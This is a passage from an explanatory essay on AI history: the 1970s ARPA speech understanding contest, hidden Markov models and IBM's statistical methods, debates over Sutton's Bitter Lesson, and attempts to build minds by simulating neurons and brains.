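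| Hearsay-II | 1,011 | 33 or 46 | 22 | 1 | 9% or 26% | 85 |
| HWIM | 1,097 | 196 | 124 | 3 | 56% | 500 |
| SDC | 1,000 | 105 | 54 | 1 | 76% | 92 |

Only Harpy clearly met the target. HWIM and SDC had much harder grammars, so their scores are weak evidence about their designs. Harpy and Hearsay-II did the same task, so their scores are easier to compare, but Hearsay-II's 9 per cent error rate comes from only two of 22 sentences. Reddy's *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding* gives Hearsay-II's error on the easier grammar as 16 per cent, from a different set of about 100 sentences.

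Erman and colleagues thought Harpy had won for three main reasons. It was efficient enough to keep considering doubtful paths, so it was less likely to discard the right one early, as selective chess programs had often done with good moves. It had better rules for the places where words meet, an advantage they called an accident of the two systems' histories. Its designers had also spent much longer debugging and tuning it.

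### Hidden Markov models

The idea of a single network in Harpy came from Dragon, a recogniser James Baker had built at Carnegie Mellon with money from the same programme. Dragon used a hidden Markov model, which was later the standard tool of speech recognition for decades.

A Markov model has a set of states and a probability for each move between them, and the next state depends only on the current one. In a hidden Markov model, an observer cannot see the states, only signals that depend on them. In speech recognition, the states are the sounds the speaker makes, and the signals are measurements of the recording.

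Suppose a program has to decide whether someone said the letter C or S. Each consists of a hiss and a vowel, in opposite orders, so two states are enough. The program cuts the recording into short slices and labels each one "rough" or "smooth". A hiss gives a rough slice 90 per cent of the time, and a vowel gives a smooth slice 80 per cent of the time. After each slice of the first sound, the speaker either stays on it, with probability 0.6, or moves to the second sound, with probability 0.4, and stays there until the end.

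The labels are rough, rough, smooth. If the speaker said C, the hiss came first, and two sequences of sounds could have produced these labels:

- Hiss, hiss, vowel: 0.9 × (0.6 × 0.9) × (0.4 × 0.8) = 0.156
- Hiss, vowel, vowel: 0.9 × (0.4 × 0.2) × (1 × 0.8) = 0.058

Together they give 0.213. If the speaker said S, the vowel came first:

- Vowel, vowel, hiss: 0.2 × (0.6 × 0.2) × (0.4 × 0.1) = 0.001
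- Vowel, hiss, hiss: 0.2 × (0.4 × 0.9) × (1 × 0.1) = 0.007

These add up to 0.008. The labels are about 26 times as likely if the speaker said C.

A longer recording has too many possible sequences to list, but the program can find the most likely one by storing only the best path to each state at each slice. A worse path to the same state can never become more likely than the best one, because what happens next depends only on the state. The work therefore grows in proportion to the length of the recording.

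People choose the states and their order. Training adjusts the probabilities to make a collection of recorded speech as likely as possible under the model.

Baker (1975), in *Stochastic Modeling as a Means of Automatic Speech Recognition*, tested Dragon on five tasks with vocabularies of 24 to 194 words. It got 83 per cent of the words right, but only 49 per cent of the whole utterances. According to Reddy, it was still more accurate than Hearsay-I, the predecessor of Hearsay-II, but five to ten times slower. Lowerre then worked out which features of these two systems mattered. According to the abstract of his thesis, *The Harpy speech recognition system* (1976), Harpy kept Dragon's network but dropped the probabilities of moving from state to state. He also used training recordings to learn some of the pronunciations and the templates for individual sounds.

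### How IBM replaced the linguists' rules

IBM's researchers attended the programme's meetings but did not compete. In *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT*, Jelinek (2009) recalls that IBM feared its customers would soon have all the computing power they needed, and that it started work on speech recognition because this was likely to require much more.

Jelinek, who led the group, had trained in information theory, and treated speech as a message that had passed through a noisy channel. If A is the recording and W a possible string of words, the recogniser should choose the W with the highest value of:

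P(A | W) × P(W)

The first part is how likely the recording is if the speaker said those words, which a hidden Markov model can estimate. The second is how likely anyone is to say those words. If the rest of a conversation makes the letter S ten times as likely as C before the program processes the recording, C is still more likely in the example above, but by only 2.6 to 1.

The group needed a way to estimate P(W) for ordinary English. One of its linguists, Stan Petrick, told the others not to worry, because he would "just make a little grammar", but he never did. The group instead counted words and estimated the chance of each word from the two before it. If "in the" occurs 100 times in a collection of letters and "office" follows it 30 times, the estimated chance of "office" after "in the" is 0.3.

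However large the collection, people will say sequences that are not in it, and a recogniser that gives these a probability of zero can never get them right. Jelinek's group therefore mixed in the frequencies of pairs and single words:

P = λ₃ × (frequency after the last two words) + λ₂ × (frequency after the last word) + λ₁ × (frequency overall)

The three weights add up to 1. If they are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a word that has never followed these two words, but follows the last one 2 per cent of the time and makes up 0.1 per cent of all words, gets a probability of 0.6 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0061. This is a very crude model of English, and it does not describe how people choose their words.

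By 1984 IBM had a dictation system with a 5,000-word vocabulary that typically got more than 94 per cent of words right, according to *Real-Time, Isolated-Word, Speech Recognition System for Dictation Transcription* (1984). In *Acoustic Markov Models Used in the Tangora Speech Recognition System* (1988), Bahl, Brown and colleagues describe a successor with a 20,000-word vocabulary that needed only about 20 minutes of speech from each new user. They gave hidden Markov models most of the credit. However, users had to pause between words.

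Jelinek's group then applied the same formula to translation. An anonymous reviewer rejected their paper in 1988, writing that "the crude force of computers is not science", much as some chess researchers had complained about brute force.

Linguistic knowledge disappeared from speech recognition only gradually. IBM's recognisers still had a dictionary that spelled out each word in about 50 basic sounds. In *Speech Research at Carnegie Mellon*, Reddy describes two attempts to recognise speech from people new to the system. One used knowledge engineering to look for reliable features of speech, and the other combined statistical learning with human knowledge. The second produced Sphinx (1987), the first large-vocabulary system to recognise continuous speech accurately from any speaker. Jelinek's group was also "sure" that a proper grammar would beat counting words, and in 1987 it paid for a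 large collection of hand-parsed sentences. Some of its more sophisticated language models improved on word counts, but Jelinek judged that the gain did not justify the added complexity, especially once the internet supplied enormous amounts of text.

From about 2010, neural networks replaced more parts of speech recognition systems. At first they scored sounds for systems that still used hidden Markov models. Later networks learned to turn recordings directly into text, without a pronunciation dictionary.

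### Sutton's version of the contest

Sutton writes that in the ARPA programme, statistical methods built on hidden Markov models beat methods that drew heavily on human knowledge of words, sounds and the vocal tract. The statistical methods used much more computation.

That fairly describes the next forty years, but not the contest. Harpy, the winner, relied on a grammar and rules about sounds that people had written by hand, and had discarded half of what makes a hidden Markov model probabilistic. It also used the least computation of the four systems in the final comparison. HWIM used the most and combined its evidence using Bayes' theorem, a basic rule of statistics, yet it misunderstood more than half of the sentences it was given.

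Jelinek's recollection is closer to Sutton's, since he calls Dragon clearly the best of the recognisers. The reports from the 1970s do not support this. Dragon got about half its utterances wrong with vocabularies of under 200 words, while Harpy misunderstood 5 per cent of sentences with a vocabulary of 1,011 words.

Sutton could reasonably reply that Harpy won because of what it inherited from Dragon. It searched widely and put off its decisions, and it learned some of its knowledge from data. The first reason Erman and colleagues gave for Harpy's success supports this reply, but their second, its better rules, counts against it. Reddy drew almost the opposite lesson from Sutton's. He called speech one of the few cases in AI where adding knowledge had made a system both faster and more accurate.

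Dennis Klatt, who reviewed the programme when it ended, came closest to describing what had happened. He wrote that searching a graph of expected sounds might strike an expert as naive and foolish, but could work very well if the graph contained the right phonetic details. In 1976 people had to supply many of those details. *Dynamic Programming Search for Continuous Speech Recognition* (Ney and Ortmanns, 1999), which quotes Klatt's passage, describes systems that estimated most of them from recordings.

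### The argument

Sutton's larger argument does not depend on who won in 1976. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Researchers can usually improve a program quickly by building in what people know about the task.
2. Programs of this kind eventually stop improving, and the built-in knowledge makes it harder for them to benefit from more computation.
3. Computation keeps getting exponentially cheaper, so within slightly more than the length of a typical research project, vastly more of it becomes available.
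4. Search and learning keep improving as computation increases.

Therefore, search and learning win in the long run, by a large margin.

Suppose, for illustration, that a hand-built program scores 70 on some test and gains one point each time its computing power grows tenfold. A learning program scores only 40 but gains ten points each time. The learning program catches up after about 3.3 tenfold increases in computing power. If the same money buys twice as much computation every two years, that takes about 22 years. Someone comparing the programs in the first decade would sensibly choose the hand-built one, because it would still score higher.

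This explains why the lesson is bitter. Researchers who build in knowledge have good reason to, because it does help, and they may spend their whole careers in the period when it does. Sutton adds that time spent on one approach can't be spent on the other.

He also supports premise 2 by arguing that the contents of minds, such as our ideas about space or objects, reflect an endlessly complex world, so nobody will ever finish writing them down. He thinks researchers should build in only the methods that can find this complexity. "We want AI agents that can discover like we can", he writes, not agents that contain what people have discovered.

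The argument would be in serious doubt if some built-in knowledge kept or increased its advantage as computation grew. In the example, the hand-built program's score would then rise at least as fast as the learner's. The same doubt would arise if computation stopped getting cheaper, or if learning methods ran out of data to use it on. A single win for a hand-built system is little evidence against the argument, because we should expect such wins if premise 1 is true.

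In his notes on "The Bitter Lesson", Michael Nielsen objects that when Sutton calls general methods "ultimately" the most effective, this could mean in five years or in a hundred. Nielsen guesses that AlphaZero's method would have lost badly to IBM's Deep Blue on the computers of 1997. If so, the IBM team was right to spend its time on details such as the value of rooks, even though its approach had no future. The objection doesn't refute Sutton, but it limits the advice anyone can take from him, because someone with a product to finish next year needs to know which methods work best now.

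Nielsen also points out that nobody uses deep learning to build pocket calculators or operating systems, and that human insight has done more than faster hardware to improve the factoring of large numbers. Calculators don't need deep learning because the theory of addition is complete. Nielsen quotes Danilo Rezende of DeepMind, who makes the more general point that the Bitter Lesson applies best where human knowledge is weak or hard to put into mathematics. Speech fits that description well, since phoneticians knew a lot about it but could not state their knowledge precisely enough for a machine.

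*Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?*, a 2025 blog post, adds that all of Sutton's examples, not only the games, have plentiful data and a goal that is easy to measure. In speech recognition, a programmer can compare a transcript with what the speaker said. Most organisations cannot define their goals so clearly, and until they do, a learning method has nothing to optimise. This restricts premise 4, but it does little to support the other side, because people who cannot say what counts as success will also struggle to write rules for achieving it.

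### Brooks's reply

The roboticist Rodney Brooks answered Sutton within a week, in *A Better Lesson* (2019). He argued that human ingenuity had moved into designing the networks and preparing their data.

Brooks's best example is convolution, which makes a network apply the same small pattern detector to every part of an image. Without it, a network would have to learn separately what a cat looks like in each corner. Sutton admits that modern vision systems have convolution and "certain kinds of invariances" built in. People also have to collect and label the images. Brooks thought that an honest account of what a system takes to build should include this human work.

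The facts support Brooks, but Sutton can accept most of them. Convolution is one idea that works for almost every photograph, whereas a grammar for questions about documents is useless for travel budgets. Sutton's argument depends on whether each new task requires more human work, and a single general design can serve thousands of tasks. Data is a harder problem for him because transcripts and labels are also human knowledge, even if the program receives them as examples rather than rules. Sutton later doubted, for related reasons, that language models followed his lesson.

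Some recent evidence suggests that researchers keep returning to specialised designs. In *The Illusion of Replacement*, Rezaee (2026) reviewed 186 papers on whether language models can replace networks designed for particular kinds of data, such as graphs, tables and proteins. Between 2024 and 2026, three separate groups of researchers tried text-like representations, found them inadequate and added structure back. Protein researchers, for instance, had trained models on sequences of amino acids as if they were sentences, then added a code for the protein's three-dimensional shape. Rezaee concludes that specialisation has been "relocated rather than eliminated", which is very close to Brooks's view.

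Language models did compete well when there were only a handful of examples to learn from. Rezaee also discusses TabPFN, a network for tables of data, which doesn't fit neatly on either side. It gets its useful assumptions from training on a huge number of artificial tables rather than from a specialised design, but people had to decide what those tables should be like.

### Why every learner needs an inductive bias

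Learning theory sets a limit on how little researchers can build in. Suppose two switches control a lamp, and a program has seen three of their four settings:

| Switch 1 | Switch 2 | Lamp |
|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | Off |
| On | Off | On |
| Off | On | On |
| On | On | ? |

If the lamp lights whenever at least one switch is on, the answer is "on". If the switches instead work like those at the top and bottom of a staircase, where flipping either one reverses the lamp, the answer is "off". Both rules fit everything the program has seen, so its answer depends on its inductive bias, however much computation it uses.

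No bias is right for every lamp. A program that guesses "on" will be wrong about staircase lamps, and one that guesses "off" will be wrong about the other kind. Ten unseen settings have 1,024 possible sets of answers, and every method of guessing gets an average of exactly five right across them. This is a small case of the "no free lunch" theorem. As Rezaee puts it, no learning algorithm can outperform all others across all possible tasks without assumptions about where the data comes from.

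The theorem rules out a learner with no built-in preferences, but Sutton never asked for one. It also gives equal weight to every possible world, including those where past observations don't help predict the future. In the actual world, a mild preference for simple patterns may be enough for a very wide range of tasks. Data can also take the place of built-in preferences. A single observation of the lamp with both switches on gives the program the right answer, even if its preferences strongly favored the other one.

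A strong bias reduces the data a model needs when it is right, but hinders learning when it is wrong. *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* (Walton, 2025) gives the example of convolution, which relies on neighbouring points in an image being related. This is true of photographs, but in a QR code you can infer almost nothing from a black square about the square next to it, so a network that makes weaker assumptions about distance may do better. Sutton and his critics therefore disagree about how useful a given bias is when data and computation are plentiful.

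### Built-in structure and scale

Measuring that requires training two systems, one with the extra structure and one without, using the same amount of computation for both, and repeating the comparison as that amount increases. Such experiments are rare. Rezaee found none that would settle the question for language models and ends by specifying one.

Brehmer and colleagues did something similar for a physics problem in *Does Equivariance Matter at Scale?* (2024). They trained networks to predict how solid objects interact. Some of the networks had a symmetry built in, so that turning the scene automatically turned the prediction. The others had to learn this. The networks with the symmetry were more accurate at every computing budget tested. The ordinary networks needed more data, but could make up for that if they trained for long enough on rotated copies of the same scenes.

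This result counts against premise 2, since the built-in knowledge showed no sign of becoming a hindrance. But it covers only one problem, and the largest budgets were far below those of a leading AI company. The symmetry is also exactly true, unlike a rule of thumb about rooks or a grammar that real speakers break, so there is no reason to expect its benefit to plateau.

Rezaee describes a comparison by Tan and colleagues in which a larger, more general system brought no measurable benefit. They took three well-known methods that used language models to forecast series of numbers, such as electricity demand, and removed the language model from each. The remaining systems were far smaller and needed up to a thousand times less computing time, yet they forecast as well or better. Sutton's lesson gives no reason to add computation that does not help, so this result is evidence against a careless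 reading of his essay more than against the essay itself.

### Expert knowledge and measured cognition

Sutton writes as though he were also refuting hard AI. He says that researchers tried to make systems work "the way the researchers thought their own minds worked", and that building in "how we think we think" fails in the long run. Both phrases describe introspection. Almost none of his examples involve researchers measuring how people think and copying the result.

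Deep Blue's rules about rooks came from chess experts, but nobody claimed the rules described how a grandmaster thinks. Hearsay-II came closer to imitating people. Erman and colleagues presumed that a listener reverses the speaker's steps, going from sounds to syllables to words to meaning, and they gave their system a level for each. But they did not build it to reproduce real listeners' errors or reaction times. Yet it was Harpy that Newell later analysed in detail as a possible model of human speech understanding, even though its designers had compiled it into a single network mainly for speed.

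Convolution, which Sutton accepts, came from studies of the visual cortex, but it copies how the brain processes images in general, not what people know about cats or chairs.

A follower of hard AI therefore has a reasonable answer to the historical part of Sutton's essay, but the theoretical part is harder to answer. If the contents of minds are too complex to write down, careful measurement will not make them simpler. ACT-R's memory equations might survive this objection, since they have only a few settings and describe a general mechanism that works on any fact. But the rules that a modeller writes for each new experiment are the sort of thing Sutton expects to pile up without end.

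## Building a mind from a model of the brain

If the contents of a mind are too complex for anyone to write down, a builder could copy the brain that learns them. A program that simulated neurons accurately enough might learn from the world as a child does, without anyone having to write rules for it. Huyck has pursued this form of hard AI for more than twenty years, and the European Union funded a far larger attempt.

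### Huyck's case for simulating neurons

In *Developing Artificial Intelligence by Modelling the Brain*, a paper from the early 2000s, Huyck argued that symbolic programs did not understand their symbols. Such a program might store the facts that a cat is a mammal and usually has a tail, but "mammal" and "tail" would be defined only by more symbols. A person who hears the word "cat" can draw on years of seeing, hearing and touching cats. Connecting symbols to the world in this way is called symbol grounding. Huyck thought that programs without it would never get beyond one domain, because programmers would have to encode a new set of knowledge for the next. One such program, Cyc, contained thousands of symbols and millions of relationships between them, and it was still far from human intelligence.

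His main objection to ordinary neural networks was that each one learned a single task. A network that had learned to sort documents on one subject was no use for documents on another. The most common networks also needed the right answers during training, whereas people learn a great deal without being told the answers.

Huyck proposed building a mind from simulated neurons because a brain grounds its symbols and handles many tasks with one network. This applies the existence-proof argument to neurons. He preferred to start with something like a simulated frog that can tell a fly from a crane, then add abilities and train all the parts together. He expected copying a whole brain at once to fail, because a mistake in the model neurons or their wiring could ruin the result, and the system would still have to learn to use its own sensors and limbs.

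Seymour Papert of MIT had already objected to this kind of reasoning in Daedalus' *Artificial Intelligence* (1988). He wrote that a biologist cannot work out how a tiger looks from knowing how life began. Likewise, experiments on a few simulated neurons may reveal very little about how someone can walk and think at once. Huyck's answer is to keep checking neural models against psychology, which is sensible but implies that neurons alone give the builder only limited guidance.

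### How a simulated neuron works

The first mathematical neuron was extremely simple. As Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025) recounts, Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts proposed in 1943 that each brain cell acts as a logic device that is either on or off. Huyck's neurons also have a sense of time. A real neuron builds up voltage as signals arrive, gradually loses it again, and sends out a brief pulse, or spike, when the voltage reaches a threshold. The leaky integrate-and-fire model reduces this to one update rule:

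new v = λ × old v + the sum of the weights w of all connections that have just delivered a spike

Here v is the neuron's voltage, and λ is the fraction that survives each time step. The program repeats four steps for every neuron:

1. Multiply the old voltage by λ, so that some of it leaks away.
2. Add the weight of each connection that has just delivered a spike.
3. If the total has reached the threshold, send a spike to every neuron further along and reset the voltage to zero.
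4. If not, keep the total for the next time step.

Suppose λ is 0.8, the threshold is 1 and each incoming spike adds 0.4. If a spike arrives at every step, the voltage goes from 0.4 to 0.72 to 0.976 to 1.18, and the neuron fires on the fourth step. If a spike arrives only at every third step, the voltage never rises above about 0.82, so the neuron doesn't fire. The timing of the signals therefore matters as well as their number, which is not true of the units in most trained networks.

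Huyck and Mitchell (2018), in *CABots and Other Neural Agents*, describe a version in which neurons also fatigue, becoming harder to fire again after firing a lot. By using time steps of 10 milliseconds instead of the usual 1 or less, they could simulate about 100,000 neurons on an ordinary PC. This is a drastic simplification. Huyck noted that some detailed simulations took days to reproduce one second of a single neuron's activity.

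### Cell assemblies and the CABots

The psychologist Donald Hebb proposed in 1949 that when neurons repeatedly fire together, their connections strengthen until the neurons act as a group, which he called a cell assembly. On this theory, each concept has an assembly whose neurons fire faster while the person has the concept in mind.

Huyck and Mitchell's simplest assemblies have five neurons, each connected to the other four. Suppose each connection has a weight of 0.3 and the threshold is again 1. Once all five neurons fire, each receives 4 × 0.3 = 1.2 from the others, so they all keep firing. If only two fire, the other three receive 0.6 and the activity dies out. The assembly is therefore a small memory that is either on or off. Unlike human short-term memory, which fades, it can stay on indefinitely.

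Huyck and Mitchell used these assemblies to build agents called CABots (Cell Assembly roBots), which did all their processing in simulated neurons. CABot1 could take a command such as "Turn toward the pyramid", look at a picture and choose the right movement, but it got no feedback from its surroundings. One version of CABot2 could drive a simulated wheeled robot to a blue box. CABot3 operated in a virtual building of four rooms joined by four corridors, with a different object in each room. After the command "Explore", it had to learn which object was in which room. It then had to follow an instruction such as "Move to the room before the room with the red stalactite", which took well over a hundred moves in all.

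The same CABot3 network ran as a conventional simulation and on Furber's computer, SpiNNaker. The agent succeeded 86 times out of 100 in the simulation and 49 on SpiNNaker, partly because images reached SpiNNaker's neurons at irregular intervals. The agent saw only 20 by 20 pixels, so it sometimes mistook a pyramid for a stalactite. If it missed a corridor, it could end up circling the room.

Making neurons do all this is a real achievement, but most of the behaviour was programmed rather than learned. Huyck and Mitchell programmed the language and planning systems using assemblies as the states of a simple machine, in which one assembly switches on the next. They acknowledged that the wiring did not match a human brain's. CABot3 learned which object went with which room, but it could explore only once. An earlier version contained a parser that took about as long as people do to process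 a sentence, which is better evidence of human-like cognition than finding the stalactite. But the agents were as specialised as the networks Huyck had criticised, and he had admitted in his earlier paper that his own work was open to the same objection.

*A neural cognitive architecture* (Huyck, 2020) proposes building a rule-based system and an associative memory out of spiking neurons, then gradually replacing the simplifications with more accurate biology. This would connect architectures such as Soar to evidence from the brain. However, people would still have to write the initial rules, which simulating neurons was supposed to make unnecessary.

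### Which of Huyck's complaints still hold

Huyck's complaint that every task needs a new network was fair at the time, but it no longer is. A single language model can now translate, write programs and answer questions about football or house plants, two of his examples of topics that might come up in conversation. His complaint about supplied answers is also much weaker now. Ordinary text contains its own answers, because each prediction can be compared with the actual next word, although developers usually add human feedback later.

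Huyck and Mitchell used a question from the computer scientist Hector Levesque, "Are crocodiles good at running the steeplechase?", to show why a machine needs a deep understanding of the world. The answer was not on the internet, so a program would have to reason about how crocodiles move. Language models now handle such questions easily. In 2018, Huyck and Mitchell also thought it unlikely that any system would pass the Turing test within ten years. In a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, judges talked by text with a person and with GPT-4.5 for five minutes. When the researchers told the model to play a particular character, the judges took it for the human 73 per cent of the time.

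Huyck argued that programs could not get beyond one domain because they lacked grounding, but models that learned mainly from text have done so. Either they have acquired enough grounding from text and pictures, or general competence needs less of it than he thought. He could still argue that a language model's words are not grounded the way a person's are.

His emphasis on continual learning has held up better. People learn throughout life, but most language models do not, and further training can make a network lose old skills. Sutton shares this concern, but according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he considers this forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backprop, an algorithm that continually resets a few little-used units so that the network can keep learning. If he is right, solving even this problem does not require simulated neurons.

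### The Human Brain Project

The Human Brain Project began in 2013 under Henry Markram, who also led the Blue Brain Project. He had said in 2009 that a detailed simulation of a human brain was possible within ten years. The project aimed to bring together what laboratories knew about the brain, build such a simulation, and use it to study disease and design new computers. Its organisers planned to spend about a billion euros over ten years.

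In 2014, hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter criticising the project's narrow aims and its management. The organisers then changed its leadership and put more emphasis on tools for other researchers. The project had cost about 600 million euros by the time it ended in 2023, and nobody had simulated a whole human brain in the detail Markram wanted. It produced a detailed three-dimensional atlas of the brain and a shared online research platform called EBRAINS, and it supported two unusual computers, SpiNNaker and BrainScaleS. BrainScaleS has electronic neurons that run 10,000 times faster than biological ones.

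Huyck and Mitchell used both machines and hoped the project would give builders of neural agents a common place to work. This was reasonable, because almost nobody outside their group had used their software. Mineault (2026), in *The Future of the Brain, past and present*, reviewed neuroscientists' predictions from 2014 and concluded that research aimed at building tools had delivered. The Human Brain Project fits that pattern. Its failure to produce a simulated brain is only weak evidence against hard AI, because the researchers never had the measurements they needed to attempt an accurate one.

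### A simulated fly brain

Researchers do have many of those measurements for the fruit fly. They cut a fly's brain into extremely thin slices, photographed them with an electron microscope, and used the images to produce a wiring diagram, or connectome, of the whole brain. In 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues turned it into a working model with more than 125,000 leaky integrate-and-fire neurons and about 50 million connections. They set the strength of each connection by counting the contact points between the two cells. They used the chemical that the sending cell was likely to release to decide whether the connection should excite or inhibit the receiving cell. All the neurons otherwise had the same settings.

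When Shiu and colleagues activated the simulated neurons that taste sugar, activity spread through the model to the neurons that extend the fly's mouthparts. They then compared the model with real flies, in some cases by switching neurons on with light or silencing them and watching whether the fly tried to feed. Most of the predictions they tested were correct. They also used the model to identify a small circuit that makes a fly clean its antennae.

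This is impressive for a model with no training and almost no adjustable settings. However, feeding and grooming are close to reflexes, with fairly short paths from the senses to the muscles. The model predicted which neurons take part in a few actions, but it did not predict what a fly would do over an afternoon. It had no body, could not learn, and left out the chemical signals that make a hungry fly behave differently from a full one.

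Janne Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) combined the fly's wiring with machine learning. They built a neural network with the connections of 64 cell types in the fly's visual system. Microscopy could not show how each cell or connection behaved, so they trained those unknown settings until the network could detect movement. The wiring narrowed down the possible solutions. The simulated cells then behaved like the real ones across 26 earlier studies, although the researchers had not trained the network on recordings from those cells.

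### Why a wiring diagram is not enough

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly 600,000 times as many as a fly's. A complete human connectome would show which cells touch, but not precisely how strongly each affects the next, how each responds over time, or how hormones and other chemicals change the whole circuit. It would also show only one moment in a brain that rewires itself as it learns. Biologists have had the wiring diagram of the worm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons, since 1986. *The Giant Hippocampus* (Seol, 2026) points out that the diagram has not given them a full account of how the worm turns sensation into behaviour.

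Seol also describes an experiment by Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording on the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple II computer. Engineers understand this chip completely and have a map of its roughly 3,510 transistors. Jonas and Kording simulated it running *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, and studied it with the methods neuroscientists use on brains. They disabled the transistors one at a time and found that some were needed for only one game. Those needed only for *Donkey Kong* carried out basic operations that the other games happened not to use, but a neuroscientist might have concluded that they were "Donkey Kong transistors". None of the methods revealed how the chip was organised.

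The experiment shows that it is hard to understand a machine from its parts, but not that copying the parts fails. The simulated chip ran the games because engineers knew exactly how a transistor behaves. With equally exact knowledge of neurons, someone might build a working copy of a brain without knowing why it worked. Such a copy would meet the definition of hard AI, since it would solve problems as the original person did, but it would not provide the psychological understanding that Huyck also wants.

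### What vision research gave to AI

Most of neuroscience's contributions to AI have come from studying small parts of the brain. Around 1960, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from cells in the visual cortex of cats. Some cells responded to an edge at a particular angle in one small part of the view, while others responded to the same edge anywhere within a slightly larger area. In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima built the neocognitron, a network that alternated layers modelled on these two kinds of cell, so that later layers could recognise whole shapes even when their position changed. Yann LeCun and colleagues later trained similar networks to read handwritten digits. In 2012 a much larger network of this kind won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin, which persuaded many researchers to take up neural networks.

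These convolutional networks copy the brain only loosely. They apply the same detector across the whole image, while brain cells in different places have no known way of keeping their connections identical. Their usual training method, backpropagation, adjusts each weight according to how much it contributed to an error. This method did not come from recordings of neurons.

The trained networks later became useful to neuroscientists. In 2014 Daniel Yamins, James DiCarlo and colleagues found that the better a network was at recognising objects, the better its internal activity predicted the responses of cells in a monkey's visual cortex. Engineers had therefore made their networks more brain-like by aiming for accuracy, at least in this part of vision.

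### Reinforcement learning and dopamine

Ideas about reward have gone back and forth even more clearly. Temporal-difference learning, which Sutton and Andrew Barto based partly on animal experiments, calculates an error each time a prediction changes:

δ = r + γV′ − V

Here r is the reward just received, V is the reward the learner expected, V′ is what it expects from now on, and γ reduces the value of later rewards. If δ is positive, things have gone better than expected, and the learner raises its earlier prediction.

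In the 1980s and 1990s, Wolfram Schultz and colleagues recorded from cells that release the chemical dopamine in monkeys' brains while the animals received drops of juice. With γ set to 1 and a drop worth 1, the formula gives:

- An unexpected drop: δ = 1 + 0 − 0 = 1.
- A light that has come to predict juice: δ = 0 + 1 − 0 = 1.
- The juice that follows the light: δ = 1 + 0 − 1 = 0.
- No juice after the light: δ = 0 + 0 − 1 = −1.

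The cells did much the same. They fired in a burst at unexpected juice, later did so at the light instead, and fired more slowly than normal when the juice did not come. Peter Dayan, Read Montague and Terrence Sejnowski saw that the engineers' formula explained the recordings.

The same thing happened more recently. In 2017 researchers at DeepMind improved their game-playing programs by making them predict a whole range of possible rewards instead of an average. Will Dabney and colleagues then looked for the same kind of prediction in mice, and reported in 2020 that some dopamine cells behaved as if they expected more reward than others did, as the new method would require. Psychology had inspired the original algorithm, but in both cases the mathematics came first and neuroscientists then used it to decide what to look for. This supports studying people and animals for ideas, but not waiting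 for neuroscience to explain the brain before building anything.

### How the two fields parted

Papert told the early history as a fairy tale about two sisters. The natural sister built models of intelligence from simplified neurons, and the artificial sister built them from computer programs. They got on well until the 1960s, when the immensely rich Lord DARPA (the US Defense Department's research agency) appeared and the artificial sister wanted his money for herself. Papert cast himself and Marvin Minsky as the huntsmen sent to kill the natural sister with their book *Perceptrons*, but added that the book had shown the limits of only one simple class of networks.

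After neural networks returned, they kept less and less of the biology. According to The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence*, artificial networks can use a far richer range of mathematical operations than biological ones, and their progress follows the speed of computers. Renato Duarte, a neuroscientist at the University of Coimbra, writes in The Transmitter's *Examining the bridge between neuroscience and AI* (2026) that the machinery of recent AI owes "surprisingly little" to neuroscience. His citation analysis suggests that neuroscientists mostly take tools from AI, while AI researchers mostly take classical concepts from neuroscience.

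David Sussillo has worked in both neuroscience and AI, with almost two decades at Google Brain and Meta Reality Labs and a post at Stanford. *Neuroscience gave AI its start. What happens now?* (2026), an interview with him in The Transmitter, presents the two fields as having grown apart. It suggests that AI will probably help neuroscience in the short term and that neuroscience may help AI again in the long term. *Toward Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence* (Zador, Richards and colleagues, 2022), which Sussillo co-wrote, called neuroscience an important driver of AI and argued for much more research combining the two. LeCun was also a co-author, so some machine learning researchers share the enthusiasm for neuroscience. But the paper's case for future benefits rests heavily on past ones, and the best examples, convolution and reinforcement learning, are decades old.

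### Is the cortex a general-purpose learner?

The two strategies would converge if the brain used general-purpose learning. Some researchers believe that the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, uses much the same learning method throughout, and that older parts of the brain steer it with inborn rewards. The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone discussed this idea when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him how people can do so much more than language models with far less data. Marblestone suspected that the answer lay more in the brain's reward functions than in its architecture, though he did not claim to know.

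Steven Byrnes, who studies AI safety, has worked out how such steering might happen. Fear of spiders is a good example:

1. An inborn circuit reacts to small, dark, scuttling shapes and makes a child flinch.
2. Meanwhile, the cortex learns to predict what the child will see and hear, and so forms a concept of a spider.
3. Another part of the brain learns which patterns of activity in the cortex tend to come just before the flinch.
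4. Later, the words "there's a spider on your back" are enough to frighten the child, though the inborn circuit understands no language.

Evolution would then have had to supply only a learning method and a set of crude signals. This is close to Turing's notebook with rewards and punishments. A faithful imitation of a person would be a general-purpose learner with a particular set of rewards.

Some experiments support the first half of this theory. Mriganka Sur and colleagues rerouted signals from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the part of the brain that normally handles sound. Cells there came to respond to edges at particular angles, and the animals reacted to the signals as light rather than sound. In people who have been blind from an early age, the visual cortex becomes active when they read Braille. Reading is too recent for a brain area to have evolved for it, yet people who learn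 to read develop one. Huyck also notes that most of the cortex has six layers with fairly similar connections.

Seol thinks the resemblance is misleading. Anatomists have divided the cortex into areas by their cells and layers for more than a century, and modern maps confirm that many of the differences between areas are consistent from person to person. For example, the main visual area has a dense fourth layer, while an area that detects motion has thicker fifth and sixth layers. Seol concludes that AI developers have made a mistake by using one design, the transformer, for almost everything. They cut a picture into 196 small squares and feed the squares to a transformer as if they were words. He would rather join several differently built modules, including one for vision, one for hearing and one for memory.

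His evidence rules out a perfectly uniform cortex, but it does not show that each area learns differently. The areas might share a learning method but have different settings, which would give each a suitable inductive bias. The ferret results suggest something like this, since the rewired cortex could handle vision, but less precisely than a normal visual area. Machines do not seem to need specialised regions, even if brains benefit from them, because transformers have done well on text, pictures and sound. The theory also covers only the cortex, leaving out other learning systems such as the cerebellum, which helps control movement, and nobody has a full list of the brain's inborn rewards.

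### Flourish

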